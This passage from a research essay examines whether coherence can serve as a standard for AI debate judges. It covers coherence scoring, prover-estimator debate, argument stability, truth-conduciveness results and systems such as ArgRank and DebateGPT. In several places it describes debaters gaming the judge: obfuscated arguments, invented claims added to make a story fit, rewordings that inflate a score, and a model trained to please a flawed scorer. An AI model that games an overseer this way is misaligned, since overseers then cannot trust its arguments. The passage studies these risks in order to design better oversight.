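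A more practical defect is that a contradiction only lowers a position's score in this model, rather than ruling the position out. Accepting all four of Anna's claims scores 12, even though U contradicts T. If U and T each had a credibility of 4, accepting everything would score 17 and beat both consistent positions, which would score 16. Thagard and Verbeurgt intend their constraints to be satisfied as far as possible, and mention that a coherence theory of truth may need a stricter rule about conflicts. Debaters could easily adopt a rule that Bob wins at once if he points to two claims in Alice's position that contradict each other.

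### Searching and comparing

Finding the most coherent position is much harder than comparing two given ones. With four claims there are only 16 positions, but with a hundred there are 2<sup>100</sup>, or more than 10<sup>30</sup>, and no computer could score them all. Thagard and Verbeurgt showed how to turn any instance of a problem called MAX CUT into a coherence problem, so an efficient general method for finding the most coherent position would also solve MAX CUT. That problem is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that the links between the groups have the greatest possible total weight. Computer scientists have never found an efficient method for it, and most believe that none exists. *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments* (2025) still treats maximising coherence as the same hard problem.

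Anna's few claims are enough to show how simple methods go wrong. In one method, she goes through the claims in some order and accepts or rejects each, whichever gains more points given the claims already placed. If she begins with T, she ends up accepting M, T and S, which is the best position, but if she begins with U, she ends up with U and S. She can't then improve her position by changing her mind about one claim at a time, because every single change lowers the score. Adding M, for instance, lowers it from 13 to 10. To reach 14, she would have to give up U and accept M and T all at once.

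A better method, which Thagard and Verbeurgt adapted from work on MAX CUT, guarantees a score of at least 87.8% of the best possible. In Anna's case the best possible score is 14, so the guarantee requires only about 12.3, and she could still accept U and S and reach the wrong verdict about the surgeon. Thagard and Verbeurgt also used a network in which each claim is a unit that excites the units it fits and inhibits those it conflicts with, until the activity settles. The network isn't guaranteed to find the best position, or even to settle. In practice it settled quickly on cases from science and law with more than 150 claims, and on the examples they tried it agreed with the guaranteed method except in how it handled ties. Ordinary disputes may be far easier than the worst cases. *The Incoherence of Heuristically Explaining Coherence* still argues that the hardness result creates a dilemma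 for the model as an account of how people reason.

A judge who only compares two positions avoids this problem. A hundred claims have at most 4,950 pairs, so with the hundred credibilities there are at most 5,050 items to add up. Alice states how far her position leads, and she and Bob then repeatedly halve the list, as they halved the range in the prime-counting game. After thirteen rounds they are disputing one item. The judge can easily see whether each position satisfies that constraint, so she only has to decide how much weight it carries.

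The circle between M and T causes no trouble here, because the debate passes subtotals up from the constraints and never passes a verdict between M and T. Thagard and Verbeurgt answer the charge of circularity similarly, by pointing out that their methods evaluate all the claims together instead of justifying them one after another.

In theory, debate can also help find the most coherent position. Irving and colleagues proved that perfect players can lead a suitable judge to the right answer on any problem in PSPACE, and this search needs very little of that power. In the holiday debate, a judge who can only rank pairs of destinations can find the best one after two moves, because if Alice proposes any other, Bob will name a better one. Likewise, Alice can propose a position, and Bob can answer with a more coherent one if there is one. The judge then compares the two scores, using a further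 debate about the sum if the list is long. So if coherence is a sum of this kind, mutual support does not in principle put philosophical disputes beyond the reach of recursive debate.

But the theorem assumes perfect players, and an AI system that can't solve MAX CUT efficiently isn't a perfect player. A better position may exist even if Bob doesn't name one. For example, if he started from U and S and searched by changing one claim at a time, he would never find M, T and S.

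### What the sum leaves out

The argument depends on splitting coherence into relations between pairs of claims, but some relations can't be split that way. Suppose Maria believes that the bakery closes on Mondays, that today is Monday, and that the bakery is open. She can consistently hold any two of these beliefs but not all three. Thagard and Verbeurgt acknowledge that their definition cannot represent a conflict like this, and say that constraints among more than two elements are very difficult to compute with.

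In a debate about two given positions, the sum is easy to check only if each constraint involves a few claims. Three-way constraints would be manageable. A hundred claims have 161,700 groups of three, which adds only a few rounds of halving, and the judge would look at three claims at the last leaf instead of two. But if a constraint can involve any number of claims, there are as many possible groups as positions, and the judge might have to consider a very large group at a single leaf.

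The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued for a more general holism. He held that simplicity and relevance belong to whole belief systems, so nobody can assess them by examining a single belief or a pair of beliefs alone. A principle that makes one moral theory simpler may needlessly complicate another. Whether the history of human violence is relevant to the surgeon depends on what else Anna believes about evolution, emotion and evidence.

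Piecemeal checking could still work, because some properties of a whole can be checked part by part. The total of a restaurant bill is a property of the whole bill, but anyone can check it line by line. Some kinds of simplicity work the same way. If simplicity means having few principles, the debaters can count the principles and subtract a point for each.

Checking a position piece by piece becomes harder when the contribution of one part depends on the others. If Anna believes that people are not resources for others to use, M gives a deeper explanation of T, and their fit might deserve a weight of 5. If she thinks the distinction between means and side effects is just a habit of speech, it might deserve 1. A judge who sees only M and T has to guess, so the problem of isolation applies to the weights too. Alice can fix this by including the background belief in the leaf, and Bob can object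 whenever she has left out something that would change the answer. That works if only a few beliefs make much difference to any one weight. On Fodor's view, nobody can say in advance which beliefs those will be, but it doesn't follow that there are many of them. People could find out how many there usually are by trying to score real disputes.

A related limit is that debaters have to compare whole positions. Thagard and Verbeurgt wanted to say that Darwin's theory is more coherent than creationism, but they could not find a way to do so within their definition of coherence. How well a theory does depends on competing claims as well as its own parts. If Alice left out the awkward parts of her position, its score would mean little, so both debaters need to take a side on every claim either of them uses.

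### Considering claims in groups

A judge who wants to know how probable T is, and not just which of two positions scores higher, has to take account of every position that includes T, weighted by its probability. When the claims form loops, she can still get the right answer by grouping connected claims so that the groups form a tree. But she then has to consider every combination of true and false within each group. The three claims about John and the robbery have 8 combinations, while a group of twenty claims would have 1,048,576.

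The size of the groups depends much more on how interconnected the claims are than on how many there are. Suppose a hundred claims form a single ring, each linked only to its two neighbours. Groups of three are enough. Each group contains the same one claim plus a different pair of neighbours from the rest of the ring, which makes 98 groups with 8 combinations each. If every claim is instead linked to every other, all hundred form one group with 2<sup>100</sup> combinations. Philosophical positions probably lie in between. Anna's views about harm, for example, have many connections with each other but few with her views about the nature of time.

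Prover-estimator debate has a similar problem, because Bob's joint distribution over q sub-claims has 2<sup>q</sup> entries. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob always has a strategy whose probabilities Alice cannot, on average, distinguish from the truth by any test she could feasibly run. The size of this strategy includes a factor of 2<sup>3q</sup>. They construct it by assigning equal probability to every combination of true and false sub-claims, then correcting the probabilities whenever some test would expose a difference from the truth. Each correction covers all 2<sup>q</sup> combinations, the number of corrections also grows with 2<sup>q</sup>, and writing out the whole distribution contributes a third factor of 2<sup>q</sup>.

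The factor is 512 for three sub-claims and about a billion for ten, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that q stays small however large the original problem is. The factor describes their construction, and they leave open how much smaller Bob's strategy could be. Nobody could carry out the construction, because each correction uses the true answers. It proves that a good strategy of limited size exists, but training would have to find one.

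So Alice could put a small loop of mutually supporting claims into one step of a prover-estimator debate, and Bob could represent all of its connections correctly. A large web with many connections would require too much computation. Comparing two complete positions avoids this problem, because each position already specifies which claims are true, and nobody has to consider other combinations of true and false claims.

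### Flaws that nobody can find

Debaters who can't search perfectly also face the obfuscated arguments problem, in which both know that an argument has a flaw but neither can find it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that such arguments arose in earlier debate experiments, although nobody had designed the experiments to produce them.

A debater can exploit claims about coherence in a similar way. Suppose Alice claims that no position is more coherent than hers. She divides the rival positions into those that accept some claim T and those that reject it, and says that neither group contains a more coherent one. Whichever group Bob disputes, she divides it again by another claim. Bob may have good reason to think that a more coherent position exists, but unless he can find it, he doesn't know which group to dispute at each step, and with a hundred claims he has to choose correctly a hundred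 times.

Prover-estimator debate deals with obfuscation by letting Bob be uncertain. If one of ten sub-claims is false and nobody knows which, he gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice then has to pick one. She will probably pick a true one, and Bob's estimate for it is off by only 0.1. If she does the same in the next round, he is off by about 0.01. Her reward depends on the size of his errors, so she gains almost nothing.

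This defence also penalises honest arguments that look the same from outside. If Alice's ten sub-claims are all true and her conclusion needs every one of them, Bob can still assign each a 10% chance of being false and make the conclusion look doubtful. Alice can win only if her argument survives small doubts about its parts, a property Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stability. A step is ρ-stable if, under any joint distribution that gives each sub-claim at most a probability ε of having the wrong answer, the verdict on the main claim has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong. When ρ is small, small doubts about the sub-claims create only a small doubt about the main claim.

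The paper's example is a debate about whether most studies find that a drug works. Suppose 400 out of 600 do. If 100 of those 400 are flawed, the remaining 300 are not a majority. Bob can cast doubt on the majority most efficiently by supposing that a random 100 of the 400 are flawed. Each supporting study then has only a 1/4 chance of being flawed, but there is certainly no majority, so ρ is 4.

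The example also helps explain a correction in the July 2026 version of the paper. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say there that an earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem, because it defined stability by changes in the probability of one sub-claim given the others. The corrected definition limits the probability of each sub-claim by itself and allows the errors to be correlated in any way. Suppose each supporting study has a 1/8 chance of being flawed. If the flaws are independent, about 50 of the 400 will be flawed, and the majority is almost certainly safe. But suppose there is a 1/2 chance that a common fault has ruined a random 100 of them, and otherwise all are sound. Each study still has a 1/8 chance of being flawed, but the majority now has a 1/2 chance of disappearing. Claims that support each other are especially likely to be wrong together, so the corrected definition covers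 the case that matters for coherence.

When Alice can't find a stable argument, the protocol rejects her claim even if it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, because the protocol cannot distinguish a true claim with an unstable argument from a false one. Stability also affects training, because the number of debates needed before the debaters get a useful signal grows with ρ<sup>d</sup>, where d is the number of rounds.

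Some of these methods do badly by this standard. When Alice halves a sum and claims exact subtotals, her total is right only if both halves are right, so ρ is 2 each round. Thirteen rounds give 2<sup>13</sup>, or 8,192, which is worse than checking all 5,050 items one at a time. Halving works well only when Bob knows the weights and can tell which subtotal is wrong. The result is far worse for the claim that no rival position is better, since a hundred rounds of the same kind give 2<sup>100</sup>.

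### Can a close contest be stable?

Alice does not need an exact total to show that her position leads. A rough sum is enough if the lead is large. Suppose that a hundred constraints of equal weight favour her position, and that she loses if errors bring the contest to a tie:

| Constraints for Alice | Constraints for Bob | Errors needed for a tie | ρ for the whole contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 2 |
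| 100 | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 99 | 1 | 100 |

Splitting the contest into several rounds cannot improve these figures. Doubts can grow by at most a factor of ρ per round, and the total growth this allows over all the rounds must be at least the figure in the last column. In the third contest, a debate would save little compared with checking all 199 constraints.

A lead that is narrow in percentage terms can still be stable, though. If a million constraints split 51 to 49 in Alice's favour, it takes 20,000 errors among her 510,000 to produce a tie, so ρ is only about 25 and no single constraint matters much. It is also harmless for two positions to differ in only a few respects, because ρ can never be larger than the number of items that could change the result. For Anna's two positions, if we treat each item in her table as simply right or wrong, ρ is 2, because the fit between M and S and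 the credibility of T could each reverse the verdict by being wrong.

That is a good score, but it doesn't help Anna much. Stability limits how much doubts at the leaves can grow as they move up the tree, but someone still has to settle them. If there is a 1/4 chance that the judge is wrong about the credibility of T, and the same chance that she is wrong about how well M fits S, the verdict can be wrong half the time without violating the guarantee. A debate between whole positions can set aside the points on which they agree and direct the judge to the intuition that separates them. If careful people disagree about how much that intuition should count, she will be as unsure of the result as she is of the intuition.

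## Does coherence count as evidence of truth?

A judge who compares whole positions rewards the more coherent one. If developers train AI systems on her verdicts, the systems learn to produce coherent positions. This is useful only if coherent positions are more likely to be true, but a careful liar can also give a coherent alibi.

### Coherent but out of touch

Philosophers have two standard objections to treating coherence as a sign of truth. The isolation objection is that coherence is only a relation among beliefs, so a system could be perfectly coherent without any contact with the world. The alternative-systems objection is that any coherent system has equally coherent rivals that contradict it. Anna's two positions on killing and saving were rivals of this kind, since only her initial judgements gave her a reason to prefer one.

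The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most coherentists answer both objections by giving a special role to beliefs that are close to experience. BonJour, in his 1985 defence of coherentism, called them "cognitively spontaneous beliefs". For example, someone might look up and find herself believing, without inferring it from anything, that there is a red book on the desk. She keeps forming such beliefs whether or not they fit her other beliefs, so if she adopted the world of a novel as her belief system, she would have to explain away thousands of them a day.

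But BonJour also has to explain why a person's spontaneous beliefs should count for more than beliefs she makes up. If spontaneous beliefs have some credibility of their own, his theory becomes a weak foundationalism. If they count only because she believes they are reliable, that belief needs support from the same system of beliefs. BonJour gradually moved away from coherentism in his later work.

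Berker holds that experiences themselves can support a belief, but only together with other beliefs. He admits that this allows people to take their experiences into account but doesn't require them to. Under the definition of coherence he tries out, three beliefs can count as coherent even if they conflict wildly with what the believer sees, so he thinks the definition needs a stronger connection to experience.

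He also denies that coherentists have to connect coherence with truth. In his view, a philosopher who values coherence only as a means to true beliefs is no more a coherentist than a utilitarian who follows Kant's rules to maximise welfare is a Kantian. When he imagines someone asking whether his kind of coherence leads to truth, he replies, "Who cares?" That may be a good defence of coherentism as a theory of justification, but AI developers can't use it. They have to care whether coherence leads to truth, because they want to know whether the code works and whether the drug is safe.

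Appeals to experience also help less in ethics, because nobody sees the wrongness of the surgeon's act the way they see a book on a desk. The closest equivalent is a judgement like T, that the surgeon acts wrongly, which people often form without inferring it. Part of the dispute is whether such judgements have any credibility of their own.

### What a second witness adds

The case for coherence is strongest when separate sources agree. Suppose a claim has a probability of 0.5, and each of two witnesses is twice as likely to assert it if it is true as if it is false. Suppose also that the witnesses are independent, which means that once we fix whether the claim is true, one witness's report makes the other's neither more nor less likely. Then

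odds after both reports = odds before × L<sub>1</sub> × L<sub>2</sub>

where each L is the number of times likelier that witness is to assert the claim if it is true. Here the odds go from 1 to 4, which is a probability of 0.8. Agreement is worth less if the second witness copies the first, and nothing if neither knows anything:

| The two witnesses | Probability after they agree |
|---|---|
| Independent, each doubling the odds | 0.80 |
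| The second copies the first half of the time | 0.71 |
| The second always copies the first | 0.67 |
| Independent, but neither is informative | 0.50 |

The last row illustrates a theorem that the philosopher Erik Olsson proved in 2002. If one report alone leaves the probability unchanged, its L is 1, and multiplying by 1 twice changes nothing. So agreement among independent witnesses can increase credibility only if the individual reports already have some.

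The theorem bears on a dispute between C. I. Lewis and BonJour. Lewis thought that unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story can make it highly probable, provided each has a little credibility to begin with. BonJour replied that the witnesses need no initial credibility, and that even agreement among habitual liars can make the story highly probable.

Van Cleve shows in *Why Coherence Is not Enough* that each was partly right, using a formula from the philosopher Michael Huemer. Suppose two people glimpse a number plate. Each has a 0.3 chance of reading the last digit correctly, and otherwise picks one of the nine wrong digits at random. The chance that both are right is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The chance that both pick the same wrong digit is 0.7 × 0.7 ÷ 9, or about 0.054. If they agree, the probability that they are right is therefore 0.09/0.144, or about 0.62.

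On van Cleve's reading, Lewis required each report to be more likely true than false. That is too strict. Each of these reports is more likely false, but the readers' agreement is still evidence because each reader does better than the 0.1 chance of a random guess. If they only guessed, their agreement would leave the digit's probability at 0.1, and if they did worse than guessing, their agreement would lower that probability. For the agreement of BonJour's liars to count as evidence, they would also have to be better than chance at telling the truth.

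Van Cleve thinks coherence also depends on knowledge from elsewhere. Agreement among witnesses isn't evidence if the trial is a dream, so the judge has to know that the reports really occurred. Most coherence is also looser than two people giving the same answer. For example, someone remembers smelling a skunk last night, remembers that the lid was on the bin, and now sees rubbish all over the ground. These fit together only given some generalisations about skunks, which people learned partly from earlier memories. Van Cleve concludes that some memories must provide knowledge without help from coherence, unless coherence can justify beliefs without the believer knowing that they cohere. A debate judge can't rely on that exception, because she has to recognise that two claims fit together before she can reward them for it.

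### When the more coherent story is less probable

A judge who compares positions needs a truth-conducive measure of coherence, not just cases of complete agreement. On such a measure, the more coherent of two sets of claims is also more likely to be true, other things being equal.

Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that coherence is not truth-conducive. In a simplified version of their argument, Jane reports that Tweety is a bird and Carl reports that Tweety cannot fly, which is an odd combination. Then Rick reports that Tweety is a penguin, which explains how both reports could be true. The three claims are more coherent than the original two, but they cannot be more likely to all be true, because the added claim could itself be false.

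Luc Bovens and Olsson replied that this ignores the evidence of the reports. Given that Rick said Tweety is a penguin, the larger set can be more probable than the smaller one was before he spoke. But their reply depends on someone like Rick having made a report. If Alice invents the penguin to make her story fit together, she has no new evidence, and her more coherent story is no more probable than the original. A judge who rewards coherence alone would encourage her to invent it.

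Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved a more general result in 2003. They assumed that the sources are independent and individually credible, and they held fixed the sources' reliability and the prior probability that all the claims are true. Even under these conditions, no measure of coherence is truth-conducive if it depends only on the probabilities of the claims and their combinations.

A small example with invented numbers shows how their proof works. A detective has two possible stories about a theft, one about the butler and one about the gardener. Each consists of three claims, and a separate witness reports each claim. The top four rows of the table give the probabilities before anyone testifies:

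| | Butler story | Gardener story |
|---|---|---|
| All three claims are true | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Exactly one is false | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Exactly two are false | 0 | 0.8 |
| All three are false | 0.6 | 0 |
| Probability that all are true, after reports that each double the odds of a claim | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| The same, after reports that each multiply the odds by ten | 0.77 | 0.85 |

With weak witnesses, the butler story is more probable, because when it is wrong it is usually wrong about everything, and three witnesses are unlikely to make three separate mistakes. With strong witnesses, the other story is more probable, because more than one mistake is very unlikely and the butler story has the higher chance of containing exactly one false claim. A measure of coherence has to rank the stories without taking the witnesses' reliability into account. Whichever story it ranks higher, some level of reliability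 makes the other more probable. Ranking them equally doesn't help, because their probabilities differ.

Olsson proved a similar result in 2005 for two witnesses who say exactly the same thing. He also assumed independence and individual credibility, but he held fixed only the judge's initial opinion of the witnesses' reliability, which she could revise as they testified. On these assumptions, any coherence measure that scores some cases of complete agreement higher than others will sometimes give the higher score to the less probable claim. One way to avoid this is to give every case of complete agreement the same score, but then we can't use the score to decide which agreements to trust.

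### Huemer's defence of coherentism

Huemer was the first to argue that witnesses who individually have no credibility gain none by agreeing. He later decided that this did not refute coherentism, and he explains why in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, a summary of his 2011 paper. He still finds coherentism implausible.

Huemer begins with how independent the witnesses must be. To exclude a witness who simply repeats what another has said, coherentists need only require that the second witness be more likely to agree with the first if the claim is true than if it is false. Under this weaker condition, reports that provide no evidence separately can provide evidence together. But the condition also has the odd consequence that the claim becomes more probable if neither witness asserts it. Huemer avoids this by redefining what it means for a witness to have no credibility, so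 that the claim's probability stays the same if one witness asserts it and the other does not.

This is consistent, but it gives each witness more credibility than it seems to. Suppose both witnesses assert the claim 40% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false. The chance that only the first asserts it is 20% either way, as is the chance that only the second does. If the probability starts at 0.5, it stays there when only one witness asserts the claim and rises to 0.67 when both do. But a judge who has heard the first witness and is still waiting for the second should already be at 0.6, because the second may agree. The first witness's assertion therefore raises the probability by itself, which is the ordinary test for having some credibility, so a weak foundationalist could accept everything in the example.

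Huemer responds to the impossibility results by pointing out that two witnesses who each assert a claim provide more evidence than one witness who asserts it twice, although the content is the same. So coherentists can deny that coherence depends only on content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this gives up one of the clearest intuitions behind the theory, that coherence is a property of what people report.

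He also objects that other things were not equal, because the individual claims may have had different probabilities beforehand. Those probabilities do differ in the detective's stories. If the three claims within each story are equally probable, each has a probability of 0.30 in the butler story and 0.43 in the gardener story. With three claims per story, using the same probability in both stories prevents the ranking from reversing.

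With four claims, the ranking can still reverse. Suppose the chances of zero, one, two, three or four false claims are 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.35 and 0.2 for one story, and 0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3 for its rival. Each claim can have a probability of 0.4 in both stories. Yet the first story is more probable than its rival if each report less than doubles the odds of its claim, and less probable if each report more than doubles them. A defender of coherence would have to hold still more things equal, and the Encyclopedia warns that this could eventually make coherence truth-conducive by definition.

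Herzberg (2014), in *A graded Bayesian coherence notion*, objects that the impossibility results treat a belief system as a set of propositions. He treats it as a set of conditional degrees of belief, such as 0.9 confidence in T given M, and concludes that the existing results don't refute coherentism. He also builds a coherence measure for such systems from BonJour's criteria. To use it in training, developers would still need evidence that higher scores correlate with true answers.

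The impossibility results show that no measure of this kind works in every case, but one could still work in most, which would make coherence a useful but fallible guide. In computer simulations by Staffan Angere, almost all of the established measures gave the higher score to the more probable set more often than not. Incoherence is also informative, since a contradiction proves that at least one claim is false. A judge therefore has better reason to penalise Alice for contradicting herself than to reward her for a small lead in coherence.

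### Debaters that learned from the same data

The simulations and theorems assume independent sources, and AI debaters probably are not independent. Developers may train both debaters from the same model, and even models from different companies learn from much of the same writing. No published work seems to apply the witness results to debate, but the calculation is easy to adapt. Ten independent witnesses who each double the odds of a claim would raise its probability from 0.5 to over 0.999, while ten copies of one witness would raise it only to 0.67.

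Debaters argue against each other, so the judge sees their agreement mainly when Bob leaves one of Alice's claims unchallenged. The zero-sum rules make his silence better evidence for the claim, since he gains by exposing an error even if he would normally accept the claim. But he can't expose an error he doesn't recognise. If both debaters learned the same mistaken account of an experiment, his silence is weak evidence that the account is true.

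The claims within one position can also depend on each other. Alice might support M, the principle about harming someone as a means, with judgements about surgery, slavery and forced labour. If she learned all three from textbooks by philosophers who already accepted M, together they give M little more support than one would alone. Daniels's independence constraint would rule out counting them separately, but applying it requires knowing where each judgement came from, which an AI system may be unable to report accurately.

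The judge and the debaters are also not independent. A debater trained on human writing has seen the surgeon case many times, usually with the verdict that he acts wrongly. If it agrees with the judge about T, that may show only that it has learned what people think, since it would be just as likely to agree if T were a widespread prejudice.

Developers could estimate how dependent two debaters are by asking both of them questions with known answers and counting how often they make the same mistake. This works for arithmetic and much of programming, but not for ethics, where there are no known answers to check against and shared mistakes may be more common.

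### Different starting points

If people who started with different moral judgements all reached the same equilibrium, their agreement might be some evidence of truth. Critics doubt that they would. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, traces this objection to Singer's 1974 response to Rawls. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argued in 2010 that reflective equilibrium is too weak to justify beliefs, because people who begin with different judgements can still disagree at the end.

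Suppose a man judges, calmly and with nothing to gain, that people ought to kill a stranger at random now and then. He adopts a principle that implies this and revises his other judgements until everything fits. He has then reached an equilibrium, but hardly anyone would say that his belief about killing strangers is now justified.

Ordinary considered judgements may also be prejudices, a worry that defenders of the method share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Elgin's concern that what people accept is "fraught with idiosyncrasy and vulnerable to vagaries of history and personality". Rawls hoped to exclude some distorted judgements at the start. Rechnitzer and Schmidt, in *Reflective Equilibrium is Enough*, argue that people should include these judgements and rely on the process of adjustment to find them. That could work for a prejudice that conflicts with most of a person's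 other judgements. If the prejudice has shaped most of them, the process may instead remove the few sound ones.

Freivogel used Beisbart and colleagues' formal model to test how far people converge. He generated 13,000 random sets of logical relations among seven sentences, and gave each set two random collections of initial commitments, as if two people were reflecting on the same topic. In 2,444 cases, each person reached exactly one full equilibrium, meaning a top-scoring view whose theory implied all of its commitments and nothing else. The two reached the same view in 648 of these cases, or about 27%.

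Complete agreement is a demanding standard, so Freivogel also counted pairs of views that someone could hold together without contradiction. The share of these pairs rose from 7% at the start to 31% at the end. Some of this increase came from people removing their own contradictions, because a pair counted as incompatible whenever either person's commitments were inconsistent. Such inconsistencies were common because the commitments were random. Reflection brought people only slightly closer together on a separate measure of how similar their views were.

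He also tested the charge that the method can justify anything. For each of 30 sets of logical relations, he tried all 2,186 possible collections of initial commitments. Typically, about 870 of them led to a full equilibrium, and these ended in only about 22 different views, so the method ruled out most views. However, every sentence appeared in at least one final view, and so did its negation, which means that someone with suitable initial commitments could reach an equilibrium that included any given sentence.

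Freivogel thinks the main cause of agreement was the model's preference for simple theories that imply a lot. One of his examples starts with three common judgements: a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages, a bystander may divert the trolley, and nobody may push a man off the footbridge to stop it. The model adopts the principle that one must let five people die if saving them requires killing one. This fits the first and third judgements but not the second, so the model gives up the second. Two people who both preferred simple theories this strongly might agree for that reason alone, and their agreement would then be weak evidence that the principle is true.

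The main simulations used sentences with no meaning, so they could not test whether reflection leads to truth. The simulated people also never spoke to each other, and real people might revise their views if they learned that others disagreed. But the community that Baumgaertner and Lassiter modelled had trouble converging even with many constraints on how its members deliberated.

Elgin has a reply to the man who thinks people should kill at random. She argues that confabulators, people who make up a coherent story, have a harder task than philosophers imagine. Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, quotes her view that they make their ordinary beliefs fit together "by sacrificing coherence between first- and second-order beliefs". Second-order beliefs are beliefs about one's own beliefs, such as beliefs about when they are reliable. The man presumably thinks a moral judgement needs a reason,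 and that he should worry when everyone else finds one of his judgements monstrous. To keep his belief, he has to ignore these standards or make an exception to them.

This is a good reply about people, who already have many beliefs about evidence and can't easily replace them all. It is less reassuring about AI debaters, because a system rewarded for coherence could invent the second-order claims too, including a plausible account of why its judgements are reliable, and the judge might have only the transcript. Bloomfield, who works on assurance cases (documented arguments that a system is safe enough to use), warns that AI tools can produce material that looks coherent without anyone understanding the system it describes. Following Elgin, he says that an account, as well as being coherent, has to be tied to reality through evidence such as test results and records of past incidents. In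 a dispute about the surgeon, the closest thing to a test result is a judgement about a case.

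## Which existing systems score a web of claims instead of a tree?

Computer scientists have built several systems that score claims by their relations to many other claims. These systems do not split a main claim into sub-claims, so they can still score claims that support each other in a circle. But each system must still choose between equally coherent positions, as Anna needed her initial judgements to do, and the systems use very different ways of doing so.

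### Ranking statements like web pages

Bricman and colleagues wanted a program that could decide who was winning a debate held in ordinary language. They gave up the standard of geometry, in which arguments start from solid premises, because it suits highly structured subjects better than the world at large. But without shared premises, a debater could win by contradicting whatever the other side said. To prevent this, they turned to coherentism and required a debater who contradicts a claim to also hold a position whose parts fit together.

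Their program, ArgRank, works in four steps:

1. Every statement in the debate becomes a point in a network.
2. A natural language inference model, which judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, gives each ordered pair of statements a weight. The weight is near 1 if the first statement supports the second, near 0 if it contradicts it, and near 0.5 if they are unrelated.
3. PageRank, the algorithm that Google first used to rank web pages, gives each statement a score for authority. Every statement starts with an equal share and passes authority to the others in proportion to the weights, until the scores settle.
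4. The program averages the scores on each side and scales the averages so that they add up to 1.

Support from a well-supported statement counts for more, and an attack from a discredited one has little effect. No statement is a foundation for the others, so a debater can withdraw one without giving up every statement it supports.

However, a debater can raise her score by repeating herself. Suppose Alice makes one point in three different wordings, each of which fully supports the other two. Bob makes three separate points, and all other pairs of statements are unrelated. With PageRank's usual settings, Alice scores about 0.57 and Bob 0.43, because ArgRank treats her rewordings as independent points that support each other.

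Bricman and colleagues then trained a language model, DebateGPT, to win debates scored by ArgRank. The model wrote every side of a debate, ArgRank scored the sides, and training reinforced whatever scored well. The researchers expected DebateGPT to behave like a lawyer, making the best case for whichever side it was arguing.

Outside information could enter through what Bricman and colleagues called facts, statements that belonged to neither side but joined the network like any others. A debater therefore gained by having their support. Bricman and colleagues compare these facts to perceptions. The comparison is generous, because the facts were also generated text, and each started with no more authority than anything a debater said. ArgRank also relies on what its inference model has learned about the world.

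The first test of the inference models used 100 valid arguments and 100 invalid ones that looked similar. One valid argument was that if the dog detects an intruder, it barks; it is not barking; so it has not detected an intruder. The invalid version concluded that the dog is not barking because it has not detected an intruder, which ignores the other things a dog might bark at. The smallest model, with 22 million parameters, scored the valid argument higher in about 70% of valid-invalid pairs. The largest, with 304 million, did so in 48%, which is no better than guessing.

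Even the small model's success seems to have had little to do with logic. When Bricman and colleagues rearranged the sentences so that, for example, the dog barked only if there was no intruder, models of every size did about as well as chance. They concluded that the models were responding to whether an argument made sense in the real world. This is a serious fault in a measure of coherence, because someone who thinks the surgeon acts rightly should still be able to see that M fits T.

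Next they tested ArgRank itself on 35 debates whose text came mostly from ChatGPT. Three members of the team judged each debate, and their majority verdict served as the right answer. ArgRank agreed with it in 19 of the 35 debates (54%), which is close to chance. A more traditional method, ASPIC+, agreed 80% of the time. But that comparison favours ASPIC+, because a person had to translate each debate into formal arguments and decide which of two conflicting premises should prevail.

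The evidence that training improved DebateGPT is weak. The final version beat the untrained one in 59% of 64 debates, but if the two were equally good, the final version would do at least that well about 8% of the time. ArgRank apparently chose the winners too. If so, the wins show only that the model learned to produce arguments that ArgRank scores highly, and ArgRank's judgments do not match people's.

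### Arguments that attack in a circle

ASPIC+ belongs to a tradition that began with the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung. In Dung's abstract frameworks, arguments have no internal structure, and the only relation between them is attack. Someone who wants to know which arguments to accept labels them by two rules, as Bricman and colleagues explain:

- An argument is "in" exactly when every argument that attacks it is "out".
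- An argument is "out" exactly when at least one argument that attacks it is "in".

Arguments that get neither label remain undecided. There may be several ways to follow the rules, and different "semantics" select different ones. Grounded semantics accepts as few arguments as the rules allow. Preferred semantics accepts as many as possible, in the sense that nobody could extend the accepted set any further. The difference matters most when arguments attack each other in a circle:

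| Attacks | Grounded semantics | Preferred semantics |
|---|---|---|
| A attacks B | A in, B out | A in, B out |
| A and B attack each other | Both undecided | Either A in and B out, or B in and A out |
| A attacks B, B attacks C, C attacks A | All undecided | All undecided |
| A attacks B, B attacks C, C attacks D, D attacks A | All undecided | Either A and C in, or B and D in |

A circle of three arguments has no solution if A attacks B, B attacks C and C attacks A. Accepting A means rejecting B, which leaves C with no successful attacker. C must then be accepted too, but C attacks A. In a circle of four, opposite arguments can defend each other.

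Anna's four claims fit this form. U and T attack each other, as do U and M, and nothing attacks S. Grounded semantics accepts only S and leaves the rest undecided. Preferred semantics gives {M, T, S} and {U, S}, the two positions she was choosing between. So the framework can find her coherent positions without a foundation, but it doesn't determine which one she should adopt.

ASPIC+ breaks such ties with preferences. In an example from Bricman and colleagues, the BBC forecasts sunshine for London and CNN forecasts rain. The two forecasts attack each other, and the BBC's wins once someone adds that the BBC is more trustworthy. If Anna likewise trusts T more than U, then U's attack on T fails, T defeats U, and even grounded semantics accepts M, T and S. These preferences bring in outside information, and Bricman and colleagues admit that the preferences often depend on what the person encoding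 the debate believes about the world. The 80% agreement with human judges may therefore depend heavily on the encoder's own opinions.

Another limitation is that abstract frameworks can't represent support. Suppose Anna adds a debunking argument that defeats T. M's status doesn't change, because M and U still attack each other. But if T was her only reason for believing M, defeating T should weaken M.

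Some researchers have therefore added a second relation for support, which they define in different ways. In some versions M needs T's support and falls when T does, while in others T is just one reason among several, so M may survive. Versions of the first kind can forbid circles of support, and some others require every chain of support to begin with evidence that needs none. These rules prevent claims from justifying themselves, but they also reintroduce foundationalism. ASPIC+ is similar because it builds each argument from premises by applying rules of inference. Arguments can attack each other in circles, but the support inside each argument forms a tree.

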